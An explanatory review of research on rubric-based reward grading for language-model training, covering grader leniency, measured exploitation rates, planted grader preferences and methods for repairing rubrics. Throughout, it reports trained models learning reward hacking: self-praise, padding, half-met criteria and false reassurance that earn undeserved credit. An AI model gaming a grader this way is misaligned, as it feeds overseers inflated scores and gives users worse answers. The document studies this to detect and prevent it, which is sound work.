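GPT-4o agreed with the researcher more than 80% of the time on 44% of the 48 criteria, but less than half the time on 10% of them. Many of the criteria with the lowest agreement concerned shape or arrangement, such as whether dots formed a valid braille cell (39%) or whether the boat's stern was the right shape (43%). These disagreements are probably grading errors, since braille, for example, has fixed rules. GPT-4o also tended to be lenient. It passed 17% of the 50 boat images, while the researcher found that none met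 the whole rubric.

### What training does with a lenient grader

A lenient grader does more harm in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earns undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by comparing runs that used the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, with runs that used the weak one, GPT-4o mini. They used the same three leading models as the reference.

Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three leading models reject:

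$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, *N<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the training grader has newly credited it, and *J<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if all three leading models mark it as unmet. Suppose the grader newly credits two items in the fever rubric, the dose (weight 0.7) and the fluids (0.3). If all three models mark the dose as unmet, the rate is 70%. If even one marks it as met, the rate is zero, so the measure is cautious.

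| Subject and grader | Agreement with leading models before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 92% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong grader | 92% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the weak grader gave credit that the leading models would have refused in only about 10% of its medical verdicts. By the end of training, such credit accounted for about two-thirds, by weight, of what the model had newly "learned". A developer who had found the grader 83% accurate before training would have had little warning of this.

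Part of the rise may come from the model running out of real improvements, which makes errors a larger share of its new credits even if they are no more frequent. Some criteria also gain and lose credit by chance, and each regained credit counts as new. The error rate among new credits therefore doesn't measure how much of the total reward was undeserved.

However, HealthBench scores suggest that the harm was real. The score of the model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then slipped to 27.7%, while the scores the weak grader gave kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader ended at 31.6%. Training a larger model did not help. With the weak grader, the exploitation rates of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

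### Three ways to get undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these undeserved credits to find out what the graders were getting wrong. GPT-5.4 described each failure in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the grader treated something as stated when the answer had only implied it or had left out the required explanation. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

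The fever question can illustrate all three. The criteria, answers and rewordings here are invented.

| Type of failure | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met criterion | Names two urgent signs and explains why each is dangerous | "Watch for trouble breathing and a stiff neck." | Split it in two: "Names two urgent signs" and "Explains why each sign it names is dangerous" |
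| Implied content | Says to set the dose by the child's weight | "Follow the dosing chart on the packet." | Add: "Referring to the packet is not enough." |
| Loose topical match | Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor the same day | "Keep a close eye on young babies." | Add: "The answer must give the age and say 'the same day' or 'immediately'." |

The first failure is a grading error, because graders in the experiment were told to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The second is harder to classify. A dosing chart usually lists doses by weight, so a parent who follows it will do what the criterion requires, and some authors would accept the answer.

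The weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures reflect limits of rubric checking in general rather than the weaknesses of one model. The wording of the criteria may also contribute, since an answer can meet only half of any criterion that contains an "and", whichever model is grading. If so, rubric writers could prevent many of the errors by rewriting the criteria, but the experiment did not test this.

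Rewording a criterion can cause new problems. Under the third rewording, an answer that said "take her to hospital now" would fail, because the criterion requires particular words. Splitting a criterion in two also doubles its influence on the score unless someone adjusts the weights.

Another convention in the same grading instructions shows how hard it can be to assign blame. When a criterion gives examples after "such as", "for example" or "including", the grader should accept an answer that mentions only some of them. In the instructions' example, a criterion lists three ways to save electricity, and an answer that mentions only LED bulbs can meet it.

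The essential criterion in the fever rubric requires an answer to mention urgent signs "such as trouble breathing or a child who is hard to wake". Under this convention, an answer could pass with only one of the two. A doctor who meant both as a minimum would call that a mistake, though the grader followed its instructions exactly. The person who writes those instructions, which the doctor may never have seen, decides how the grader reads thousands of criteria written by other people.

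### Do graders respond to what a criterion says?

A more basic worry is that a grader may barely use the criterion's text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a language model reverse the meaning of criteria from 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They kept the answers the same, so they expected every verdict to flip. Only 16.8% flipped for answers written by Google's Gemma 7B, and 32.2% for those by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

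Both figures come from the same grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as the starting point for their own training. They also tested a newer Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as a grader, and it agreed with the leading models on only 62% of medical criteria. The poor result from the 7-billion-parameter model is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about the graders that well-funded developers use.

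The test also probably overstates the problem. In most cases where the verdict did not flip, the grader marked both the original criterion and its reverse as "not met" (82.4% of all cases for Gemma's answers and 64.7% for Llama's). Both verdicts can be correct. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend a doctor's visit and its reverse requires the answer to advise against one, an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither.

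A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a language model write one answer to meet it and another to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the grader got both answers right in 37.7% of cases, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%. It marked the criterion as met for 59% of the answers written to meet it and 40% of those written to violate it. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, since another small model wrote them, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Even so, a model trained on a reward this noisy would learn slowly at best.

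Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the answers. Its balanced accuracy was about 80% or more, much better than chance. They treat this as a warning sign, but even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria, such as stating an exact dose, are much harder to meet and few answers will meet them, while most answers will meet easier ones, such as suggesting a doctor's visit.

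### Telling wording apart from randomness

When a grader changes its verdict after someone rewords the question, the new wording may not be the cause. Many graders give different verdicts when they see exactly the same text twice. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the two effects. They measure how often a grader agrees with itself across two wordings, then subtract how often it agrees with itself when the wording doesn't change:

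$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on identical wording}$$

One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" On another task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku rated how coherent summaries were. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it changed.

The subtraction can mislead when a grader is very erratic. On that task, DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its rating only 67% of the time when the wording was identical and 62% when it changed. The 5-point gap doesn't show that the grader is stable, because its ratings already varied so much that new wording could lower agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out any result where a grader agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

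They tested 25 graders on four tasks, and the average cost of rewording was negative on all of them:

| Task | Average change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Choose the answer people preferred | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | −3.4 |

After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, the researchers found that only the first two effects were clearly larger than 2 points, their threshold for practical importance. Reducing the five-point scale to "high" or "low" cut the loss on coherence from 18.1 to 7.4 points. This is a good argument for yes-or-no criteria over the finer scales that some rubric methods use.

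These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of rewording a criterion, because Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the general instruction rather than a rubric item. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found serious design faults, including a layout that always put the correct answer first. The new version includes no OpenAI models. It also measures only consistency, so a grader that is wrong in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score.

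In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini three versions of each rubric (the original, one with the criteria in reverse order and one reworded) and compared its scores with human scores. Results tended to shift more between versions for methods that give the grader the raw rubric than for the researchers' own method, RULERS. The comparison doesn't correct for how much the grader's scores vary when the rubric stays the same, so some of the shifts may be random.

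RULERS has a model turn the rubric into a detailed checklist once, then applies it to every text. When Hong and colleagues removed this step and let the grader interpret the rubric afresh each time, agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of these drops are within the margin of error. Fixing one interpretation makes a grader more consistent, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may preserve any vagueness in the original rubric.

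### Which edits bring graders closer to people?

Several changes to how a rubric is presented to a grader can help, but their effects depend on the task and the model. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested some of these changes on student essays and on answers to instructions. They measured agreement with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the texts identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The essay figures here cover only the word-choice criterion on one essay question.

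| Grader and task | All criteria at once | Each criterion separately | Separately, with examples and any extra context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, essays | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

On the instruction task, asking about each criterion separately made by far the largest difference. When the graders answered all the yes-or-no questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". This bias may have affected the exploitation rates above, because the graders in those experiments also judged a whole rubric at once. But when Mahmoud and colleagues' graders judged medical criteria one at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Huynh and colleagues used older models, which may handle long lists less well.

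Examples helped GPT-4o grade essays but made little difference on the instructions task. Huynh and colleagues point out that the example essays answered the same question as the essays being graded, under the same criteria, while the examples for the instructions task came with different criteria. This favours rules shared across prompts over rubrics written for each prompt. OpenAI could give its grader worked examples for each of its 21 criteria because it applied the same criteria thousands of times. When a criterion applies to only one question about fever, the grader has no graded answers to learn from unless someone produces them.

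Splitting an overall judgment into separate criteria did not reliably improve graders' agreement with people. It tended to help on the essay question with the most complicated overall rubric, but on the two questions with simpler rubrics, GPT-4o mostly agreed with people more on the overall score than on the separate criteria. A grader has no single reading to match when people read a criterion differently. On the instruction task, graders agreed with people more when all three human annotators had agreed with one another.

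How often graders disagree also depends on the type of criterion. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade research reports against 931 criteria written by experts. The models disagreed on 14 to 15% of verdicts when a criterion asked for a list or for depth of coverage, but on 27.9% when it asked for critical analysis. Under the same rubrics, the same reports from OpenAI's research tool earned 62% of the available points from Claude and 77% from Gemini.

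Rao and Callison-Burch also compared three graders under different settings, such as adding examples or taking several votes. Switching to another company's model changed accuracy far more than any setting did. Taking the majority verdict from several Gemini runs raised its accuracy by about one percentage point at most, as one would expect if it usually repeated the same mistakes. Gemini also often missed padding, recognising only 14% of the answers labelled too long, compared with 70% of those labelled too short. This is worrying because rubric training makes answers much longer.

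The most telling result comes from a chemistry course where teaching assistants had marked students' answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini matched their marks 78.0% of the time with no examples and 80.7% with five. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019 that earlier researchers had trained on the assistants' marks, matched them 86.8% of the time. RoBERTa is unlikely to have been better at chemistry. It probably learned from the marks how the assistants applied each criterion, including what they let pass, which Gemini could not recover from the text of the criteria despite being much more capable.

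### Preferences that no criterion mentions

A grader can also reward things that have nothing to do with the criteria, and rewording a criterion would not remove such a preference. Developers usually can't tell which preferences a grader has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted some. Their test environment, CHERRL, gives each answer an ordinary rubric score and adds 0.5 if another grader detects a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessings, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format.

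They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on instruction following and medical questions, with one planted preference at a time. The model learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight combinations of task and preference. The exceptions were the blessings in instruction following and the format in medical questions, perhaps because the model rarely produced them there by chance.

How soon the model found a preference depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this early in training with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when answers with the feature are more likely to be good and below 1 when they are less likely. On the instruction tasks, the results were as follows:

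| Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The medical tasks showed the same order, with exploitation starting between steps 68 and 460. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for real quality also reinforces the features that accompany it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a grader's most dangerous preferences are for features that good answers often have. Many good medical answers include advice to see a doctor, so a model would probably learn to exploit a grader that overvalued this advice sooner than one that overvalued self-praise.

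A preference found late in training can still do the most damage. Training on instructions without a planted preference raised the model's score on a separate instruction-following test from 31.7% to 33.3%, but with the preference for self-praise, the score fell to 23.7%. A developer who stopped checking after the first few hundred steps would have missed the problem.

### How much does a better grader fix?

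Replacing a weak grader with a strong one removes much of the harm. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the change cut undeserved credits to about a seventh and reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated by judges who did not see the rubric. With the weak grader, the trained model's rating fell by 2.26 points out of 7 in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong grader, it fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science. Some of the remaining fall is due to what the rubrics omit.

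Beyond that level, it is hard to tell whether one grader is better than another. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical experts, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The weak grader scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2, and the three leading models between 79.7 and 80.9. The results in science were similar. By this measure, the strong grader agreed with the experts as closely as the models used to find its mistakes. An expert might therefore have sided with the strong grader on some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the leading models rejected. However, the comparison used ordinary answers from older models, and the leading models may be better at spotting answers that training has shaped to look right.

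Each leading model agreed with the majority of the others on 95 to 97% of verdicts, far more often than HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another. This may be because the models read criteria more carefully than people, or because they share reading habits that the criteria's authors don't. More capable models may no longer have trouble with the half-met criterion in the fever example, but whether "follow the dosing chart on the packet" should count as setting the dose by weight depends on what the criterion's author wanted, and the author may not have decided.

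## Can criteria be checked and repaired without new human judgment?

People may decide what a criterion means only after seeing an answer that partly meets it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine people who build products with language models. They showed the participants a model's outputs for 100 tweets. Each output listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from the tweet, with a sentence describing each. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce yes-or-no checks for these outputs with a tool called EvalGen. EvalGen suggested criteria, and while it wrote programs and grader prompts to apply them, the participants marked outputs as good or bad. It then kept the version of each check that best matched their marks.

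Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded outputs. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another wondered whether the model could turn the hashtag #Nike into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can settle criteria completely before judging outputs.

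The study supports a weaker conclusion. Most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may come from people learning an unfamiliar task. Only three did another round of revision, too few to show whether criteria eventually settle. Nobody tested whether the revised criteria were better than the originals, or trained a model on either.

One disagreement shows why repairing a criterion may require a person. Two participants had the same rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any name that appeared in a hashtag, and the other objected only to the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the symbol, so it suited only the second. A more capable language model could not have worked out from the rule what each participant wanted.

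### Attacking a rubric before training

Even so, developers would like to repair rubrics without consulting people each time. One approach is to look for loopholes before the trained model finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with a group of language models:

1. One model writes a rubric from the user's question.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault.
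3. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.
5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

In one example, the faulty answer to a question about the capital of France names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, and the revised one also catches the wrong continent.

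The researchers tested the finished rubrics on nine collections of answer pairs in which one answer was already labelled as better. The rubrics identified that answer with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out faulty answers.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, found a similar benefit from looking at answers. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics and asked a language model which version was better. For HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original rubric 40% of the time when comparing the rubrics' text and 91% when comparing answers written to satisfy each version. This appears to be the same difficulty that Shankar and colleagues' participants had in judging criteria without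 examples.

No person takes part in RubricArmor's repairs, but the quality judge has to determine what counts as a serious fault. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. If the judge wrongly treated antibiotics as necessary for every fever, it could approve an attack on a correct answer and make the rubric worse.

### Changing how the criteria add up

Other repairs keep the content of the criteria and change how they become a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum itself causes much of the harm in rubric training, because an answer can miss the most important point and win the marks back with easier ones. Its method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets everything in the group:

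$$R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here *qᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *I<sub>k</sub>* is the set of criteria in group *k*, and *w̃<sub>k</sub>* is their total weight. Each group also has a "failure clause", which describes a fault that cancels all of the group's credit.

Suppose the fever rubric has a safety group (urgent signs and no aspirin, total weight 1.8) and a home-care group (dose and fluids, total weight 1.0), and the safety group's failure clause is "falsely reassures the parent".

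| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything except fluids | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Adds "Offer drinks often. A child who is drinking well cannot have a serious infection." | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Meets everything but suggests aspirin | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Adding the false reassurance now lowers the score instead of raising it. This works only because the person or model that wrote the clause accounted for false reassurance.

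The experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the trained model's answers against HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians had written and which were not used in training. The last column gives scores on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria.

| Reward used in training | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
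| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria, while halving the maximum answer length recovered almost none. The weighted sum therefore seems to cause harm in addition to the harm caused by what the criteria omit. But a single overall score did as well as ProRubric, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a grader combines criteria better than fixed weights do.

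For example, when given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. The ProRubric model wrote half as much and met both criteria.

Repairing the reward is not always the best remedy. ProRubric still left the model far below its starting point on the consensus criteria. Training the same model to imitate sample answers, with no rubric reward, raised the score to 66.3, although it lowered scores on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

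### Making the rubric harder to exploit

A simpler idea is to keep changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes about 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to the prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to look "well organised", no longer earns a reward every time.

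The reward came from GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, grade answers to a separate set of questions. They treated its score as the best available measure of quality. On science questions, that score averaged 50.4% over the last third of training with the full rubric and 57.4% with half the criteria removed. On hard HealthBench questions, the averages were 28.2% and 30.1%.

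Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the model trained with the full rubric peaked at 67.5% around step 200, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. A developer could have gained more by stopping training there than by using dropout. But the peak didn't show in GPT-4o mini's scores, so a developer would have needed the stronger grader to find it.

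### Finding new criteria in fresh answers

None of these repairs uses the trained model's own answers to find out what the rubric has missed. OnlineRubrics does, as Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain. They began with about 3,400 prompts whose rubrics people had written. Each time the model is about to learn from a prompt, the method goes through four steps:

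1. The current model and an earlier version of it each write eight answers.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the current model's answers with the old and new criteria together, and the model learns from those scores.

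Suppose the current model has begun to write "The following advice is the most relevant" above its advice about fever, because the phrase raises the grader's score. The earlier version doesn't do this, so o3-mini can compare the two answers and add a criterion against self-praise. If neither answer mentions the child's age, o3-mini can't add a criterion about it, because its instructions require every new criterion to be based on one of the answers, not on its own knowledge.

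Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They show that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. They assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, an assumption that Sadler's work on assessment calls into question.

Training with OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over training with the original human rubrics alone. The tests included prompts with unaltered human-written rubrics, so the trained model could not gain simply by meeting criteria that o3-mini had generated. *DR Tulu*, a project that trains a model to write research reports, also updates its rubrics as the model changes.

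### Using people's preferences to choose criteria

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from recorded preferences, the kind of data that rubrics were supposed to replace. It starts with 1,000 pairs of answers and a recorded preference for each pair. In most of the collections used, these preferences came from people. A language model lists 5 to 15 ways the answers in each pair differ and scores both answers on each. The method then groups similar items and rewrites them as general criteria. In one collection, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20.

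A criterion can separate many pairs of answers without showing which answer is better. For example, answers often differ in length, but the longer one may be preferred only half the time. The repair step therefore keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it often enough. On 3,000 new pairs from each collection, this raised the rate at which a grader picked the preferred answer from 65.0% to 68.6%. The best rival method did about as well. With the smallest of three graders, the repaired rubric did worse than no rubric.

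Roy and colleagues also tried to make the criteria harder to exploit. An attacker wrote answers designed to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a repair model reworded the criteria those answers exploited. The share of successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but the rubric did not get better at predicting human preferences (its accuracy was 65.0% before and 64.9% after). Another model decided which attacks had succeeded. When three human annotators checked the attacks it flagged, a majority agreed that they were exploits in only 72.7% of cases.

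### What happens when graders settle a dispute themselves?

When several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording is probably unclear. A model can find and rewrite such criteria without human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether such rewriting makes graders agree more with people or only with one another. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation.

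Their five graders were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They judged news summaries from the SummEval dataset, medical answers from HealthBench and chatbot replies from the USR dataset, all of which people had already rated. The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset to find the criteria on which the graders disagreed most often. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of these criteria after seeing the disputed answers and the graders' reasons, but no human ratings.

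Any rewriting might make graders more consistent, so Han and Kim included a control. The same model, given the same instructions, rewrote 23 criteria chosen at random from those the method had not selected. In the table, agreement among graders is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured differently for each dataset, so those figures can't be compared between rows.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among graders | Difference from the control | Change in agreement with people |
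|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the graders from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other criteria did not. The graders' agreement with the experts showed no detectable change (95% interval from −0.037 to +0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement showed an effect by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for nine comparisons.

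Agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, although chance could explain each difference. Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may lead every grader to adopt a clear reading that differs from what the human raters had in mind. In the fever rubric, a rewrite might state that "follow the dosing chart on the packet" counts as setting the dose by weight. All five graders would then agree, even if the doctor who wrote the criterion wanted the answer to mention weight.

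Han and Kim's results can't rule out a small benefit, because they did not test for equivalence and the human ratings are noisy. On HealthBench, the method changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the items. The rewriting model also came from the same company as three of the graders. Han and Kim registered the plan themselves, not with an outside body, and list the changes they made to it before the evaluation. They recommend using graders' disagreements to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

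### Can a repair succeed without people?

Except for PReMISE, these methods can repair a rubric without anyone judging new answers. But the researchers needed evidence from outside the method to show that the repair had helped, and that evidence usually came from people or from a model they trusted to stand in for human judges.

| Method | What guides the repair | What the researchers checked it against |
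|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Faulty answers written by a model | Labelled answer pairs; GPT-4.1's judgments after training |
| ProRubric | A model's grouping of the criteria | Physicians' criteria, applied by a model |
| Rubric Dropout | Chance | A stronger model's scores |
| OnlineRubrics | Differences between fresh answers | Human-written rubrics and public tests |
| PReMISE | Recorded preferences | Preferences on new pairs |
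| Rewriting disputed criteria | Disagreement among graders | Human ratings |

Mathematics and code are mostly an exception, because a program can confirm that the better answer won.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, provide the best counterexample to the idea that repairs need human labels. They use the same signal as Han and Kim, disagreement among graders, but discard the disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Each criterion gets a score based on how many answers all the graders agree about:

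$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

If the graders agree on 9 of 10 answers, a criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree on 7, it scores 0.67. The strictest version keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. On JudgmentBench's legal tasks, this filter raised the graders' agreement with human verdicts from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

That is a large gain from a method designed to need no human labels. It shows that disagreements among graders can be used to identify verdicts people would reject. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the gain suggests. A criterion's score correlated only slightly (0.13) with how well the graders matched people on it. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the panel for JudgmentBench as a mix of humans and language models. If the filter used that panel, human verdicts did help to choose the criteria.

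Discarding criteria also makes the task easier, because the comparison covers only the criteria that remain. Similarly, NVIDIA's labellers agreed more once the company had removed contested items. The discarded criteria may be the ones that matter most. Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders disagreed about twice as often over critical analysis as over lists, so a strict filter could leave a rubric that rewards lists. The filter would then have replaced a wording error with a coverage error, which can't be detected by measuring agreement on the remaining criteria.

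Human verdicts also showed that the filter had not removed the language models' leniency. The models marked criteria as met 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. A filter based on disagreement can't detect leniency that all the graders share. The counterexample shows that a repair can bring graders closer to people without human labels, but the researchers needed human verdicts to know that it had done so.

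### A procedure for checking a rubric

The evidence points to a procedure in which people judge whole answers and the developer uses their choices to test the criteria.

1. **Collect comparisons.** Take pairs of answers from the model in training and from its starting version. Have several people choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the rubric, and set some of the pairs aside.
2. **Grade each pair twice.** The grader chooses an answer once with the rubric and once without it.
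3. **Read the disagreements.** Start with the pairs where the rubric led the grader away from the people's choice, and show the verdicts to whoever wrote the criteria.
4. **Revise the rubric.** Test the new version on the pairs set aside, because the developer has already fitted it to the others.
5. **Repeat with fresh answers** as the trained model changes.

In an invented example, the developer has 400 comparisons. The grader matches people on 270 without the rubric and on 290 with it, because the rubric corrected 40 pairs and spoiled 20. If the rubric made no difference, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time, so the rubric probably helps. The 20 spoiled pairs are the most useful to read. If the grader misread a clear criterion in one of them, the developer needs a better grader or better instructions. If the grader judged every criterion correctly and the worse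 answer still won, the rubric probably omits something or gives it too little weight.

Grading without the rubric matters because a rubric can make a grader worse, as PReMISE's did with the smallest grader. Grading without it can also expose a failing training run. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they didn't.

The first check should come early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a run in which a model trained on a weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on the physicians' consensus criteria within 50 steps. People can't judge hundreds of pairs every few steps, but a stronger model can grade a sample that often, as in the Rubric Dropout experiments. The developer could ask people for new comparisons when the grader's scores start to fall while the reward keeps rising.

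Human comparisons also have faults. The lawyers in JudgmentBench often preferred longer documents, so some pairs should contain answers of similar length. Having several people judge each pair shows how often people agree with one another. A developer shouldn't expect a grader to agree with people much more often than that.

Roy and colleagues point out that preferences are a poor guide for rules meant to override them. For example, a user who asks for malware will prefer the answer that supplies it. To check a refusal rule, a developer needs comparisons from people who know the policy, like the members of OpenAI's research team who judged its rule-based rewards.
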